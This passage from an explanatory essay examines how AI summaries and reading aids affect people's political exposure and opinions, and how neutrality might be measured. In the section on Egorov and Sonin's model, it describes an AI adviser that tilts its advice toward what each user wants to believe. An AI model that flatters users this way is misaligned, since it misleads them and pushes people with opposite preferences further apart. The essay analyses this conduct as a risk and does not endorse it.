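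The size of the increase depends heavily on how much an AI answer counts. Lee and colleagues counted each answer as equal to an opened article, but the published figures imply that answers averaged about 120 words and articles more than 1,200. If an answer counts as half an article, the increase on shared topics falls from 69 to about 35 per cent. If answers are weighted by length, the increase is roughly 8 per cent. That is probably too low, because people spent so little time on each article that many must have been skimming.

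Pairs of readers with AI answers also saw more similar topics, mostly because more readers had some recorded reading. The average similarity score, which would be 1 for two people who divided their attention identically, rose from 0.026 to 0.068. A pair scored zero if either person had no recorded reading, and AI answers appeared without a click. About 89 per cent of readers with AI answers had some recorded reading, compared with 60 per cent of the control group. Among pairs in which both people had some, the score rose only from about 0.070 to 0.086, by a rough calculation.

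The experiment measured what people consumed, not what they believed. Two readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same answer about immigration, and the Post didn't ask what they concluded. The similarity scores also compare topics, so they don't show whether people saw the same arguments. Lee and colleagues warn that AI answers may leave out qualifications or favour one account of events. If they do, greater overlap means more readers have the same gaps in their knowledge.

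### Slant that moves everyone

A factually accurate summary can still influence opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of protests in 1968 by students demanding courses on minority cultures. Some read text from Wikipedia and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. All participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

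Opinions averaged 3.47 after the Wikipedia text and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, where higher scores are more liberal. The difference was small (d = 0.14). The average was 3.67 when the model was told to frame events in a liberal way and 3.36 when it was told to be conservative. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's text did, but that doesn't mean they were less fair.

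The liberal framing shifted the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount. A parallel shift leaves the groups as far apart as before, so a study that measured only polarisation would miss it. The conservative framing had a detectable effect only on conservatives, and there was strong evidence that it didn't shift liberals' views. An aid with that slant might therefore widen the gap between groups as well as shift the average view.

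These effects may be smaller on familiar subjects. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that the team deliberately chose events few people know much about. Karell thought they would probably have found no effect with an event that many people already have firm views about, such as the September 11 attacks. Nobody yet knows whether small shifts add up over hundreds of summaries.

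Using several aids wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may draw on the same sources. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a newsletter article about an experiment in Japan, reports that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while some campaign websites let them collect everything. Models can then treat a party's own claims as neutral information. The article adds that developers' efforts to avoid accusations of bias have made models less likely to evaluate such claims, so they often repeat them.

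Two people can also get different answers from the same aid if it adapts to each of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of an AI adviser that has more information than its user. The adviser's goals are to be accurate and to make the user feel well served, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who are unaware of the tilt mistake it for information. Their political preferences then distort their factual beliefs, and the beliefs of people with opposite preferences move apart.

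Users who expect the tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from a straightforward adviser. Suppose a supporter of a higher minimum wage asks how many jobs the last increase eliminated, and the software would say "not many" whether the true figure was 10,000 or 30,000. A sceptical user will doubt this answer but can't tell which figure is right. In the model, greater scepticism can even make the advice itself worse. People who know less to begin with need more help, but the advice they get is less informative and more tilted.

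Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion matters most when a person's preferences differ from their expectations, as with someone who supports a higher minimum wage but suspects that it reduces employment. This conflicts with the usual picture of an echo chamber, in which the main danger is to people whose preferences and beliefs already match.

The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how strongly any real product tilts its answers, but it suggests an advantage of giving every reader of an article the same notes, since a company can't then flatter each reader separately. The drawback is that any slant in the notes reaches everyone.

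### What would count as neutral

If one aid serves millions of people, its developer needs some way to check that it doesn't favour one side. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejects the idea that AI should never persuade anyone. People should sometimes change their minds, and a model trained to have no effect on how people vote would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to prevent that. Accuracy isn't enough to make an aid neutral either, because true statements can mislead, as the experiment with historical summaries illustrates.

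Stray proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. Among the answers that both sides approve of at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. For example, if 80 per cent of one side and 40 per cent of the other approve of a first draft, 60 per cent of each side approve of a second, and 50 per cent of each side approve of a third, the second is best, because approval of the first is unequal and approval of the third is lower.

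This can be measured without a company having to decide which side is right. An answer also doesn't have to treat both sides as equally well supported. Someone who doubts that vaccines are safe could agree that an answer describes their view fairly, even if it adds that nearly all experts disagree.

People may not answer so generously, since Rathje and colleagues found that they tend to see chatbots that disagree with them as biased. If people treat the survey as a vote on who is right, the standard will favour vague answers. Suppose 90 per cent of one side but only 20 per cent of the other approves of a clear and accurate answer, while 45 per cent of each side approves of a vague one. The vague answer wins, so the side that rejects the evidence has in effect vetoed the accurate answer, which is another way of producing false balance.

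Someone also has to decide what the sides are. A survey of Democrats and Republicans about the minimum wage might miss groups whose interests neither party represents well, such as small employers or young people who can't find a first job.

Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result, and offers it as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge. That limit seems sensible. The process suits questions about values, but developers should check factual claims, such as how many jobs were lost, against the evidence. For a reading aid, the survey would also have to cover many rebuttals, because any single rebuttal is one-sided by design. People from both parties could then judge whether the aid is as tough on left-wing columnists as on right-wing ones.

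The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI each published their own test for political bias in late 2025, both using AI models as graders. Anthropic's test gives a model matching requests from opposite political sides, then checks whether the replies are equally helpful and acknowledge opposing views. OpenAI's test checks for several kinds of bias, including replies that present only one view when several are reasonable.

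These tests are much cheaper than surveys, so a company can repeat them whenever it changes a model. But a reply can mention an opposing view without giving grounds for it, as some of the notes in the Los Angeles Times did. An AI grader may also share the slant of the model it is grading, especially if the same company trained both. A developer could reduce this risk by having an AI model grade every rebuttal and asking people from each party to grade a random sample of a few hundred. If those people regularly found a slant that the AI grades didn't reflect, the developer would know not to rely on the AI grades.
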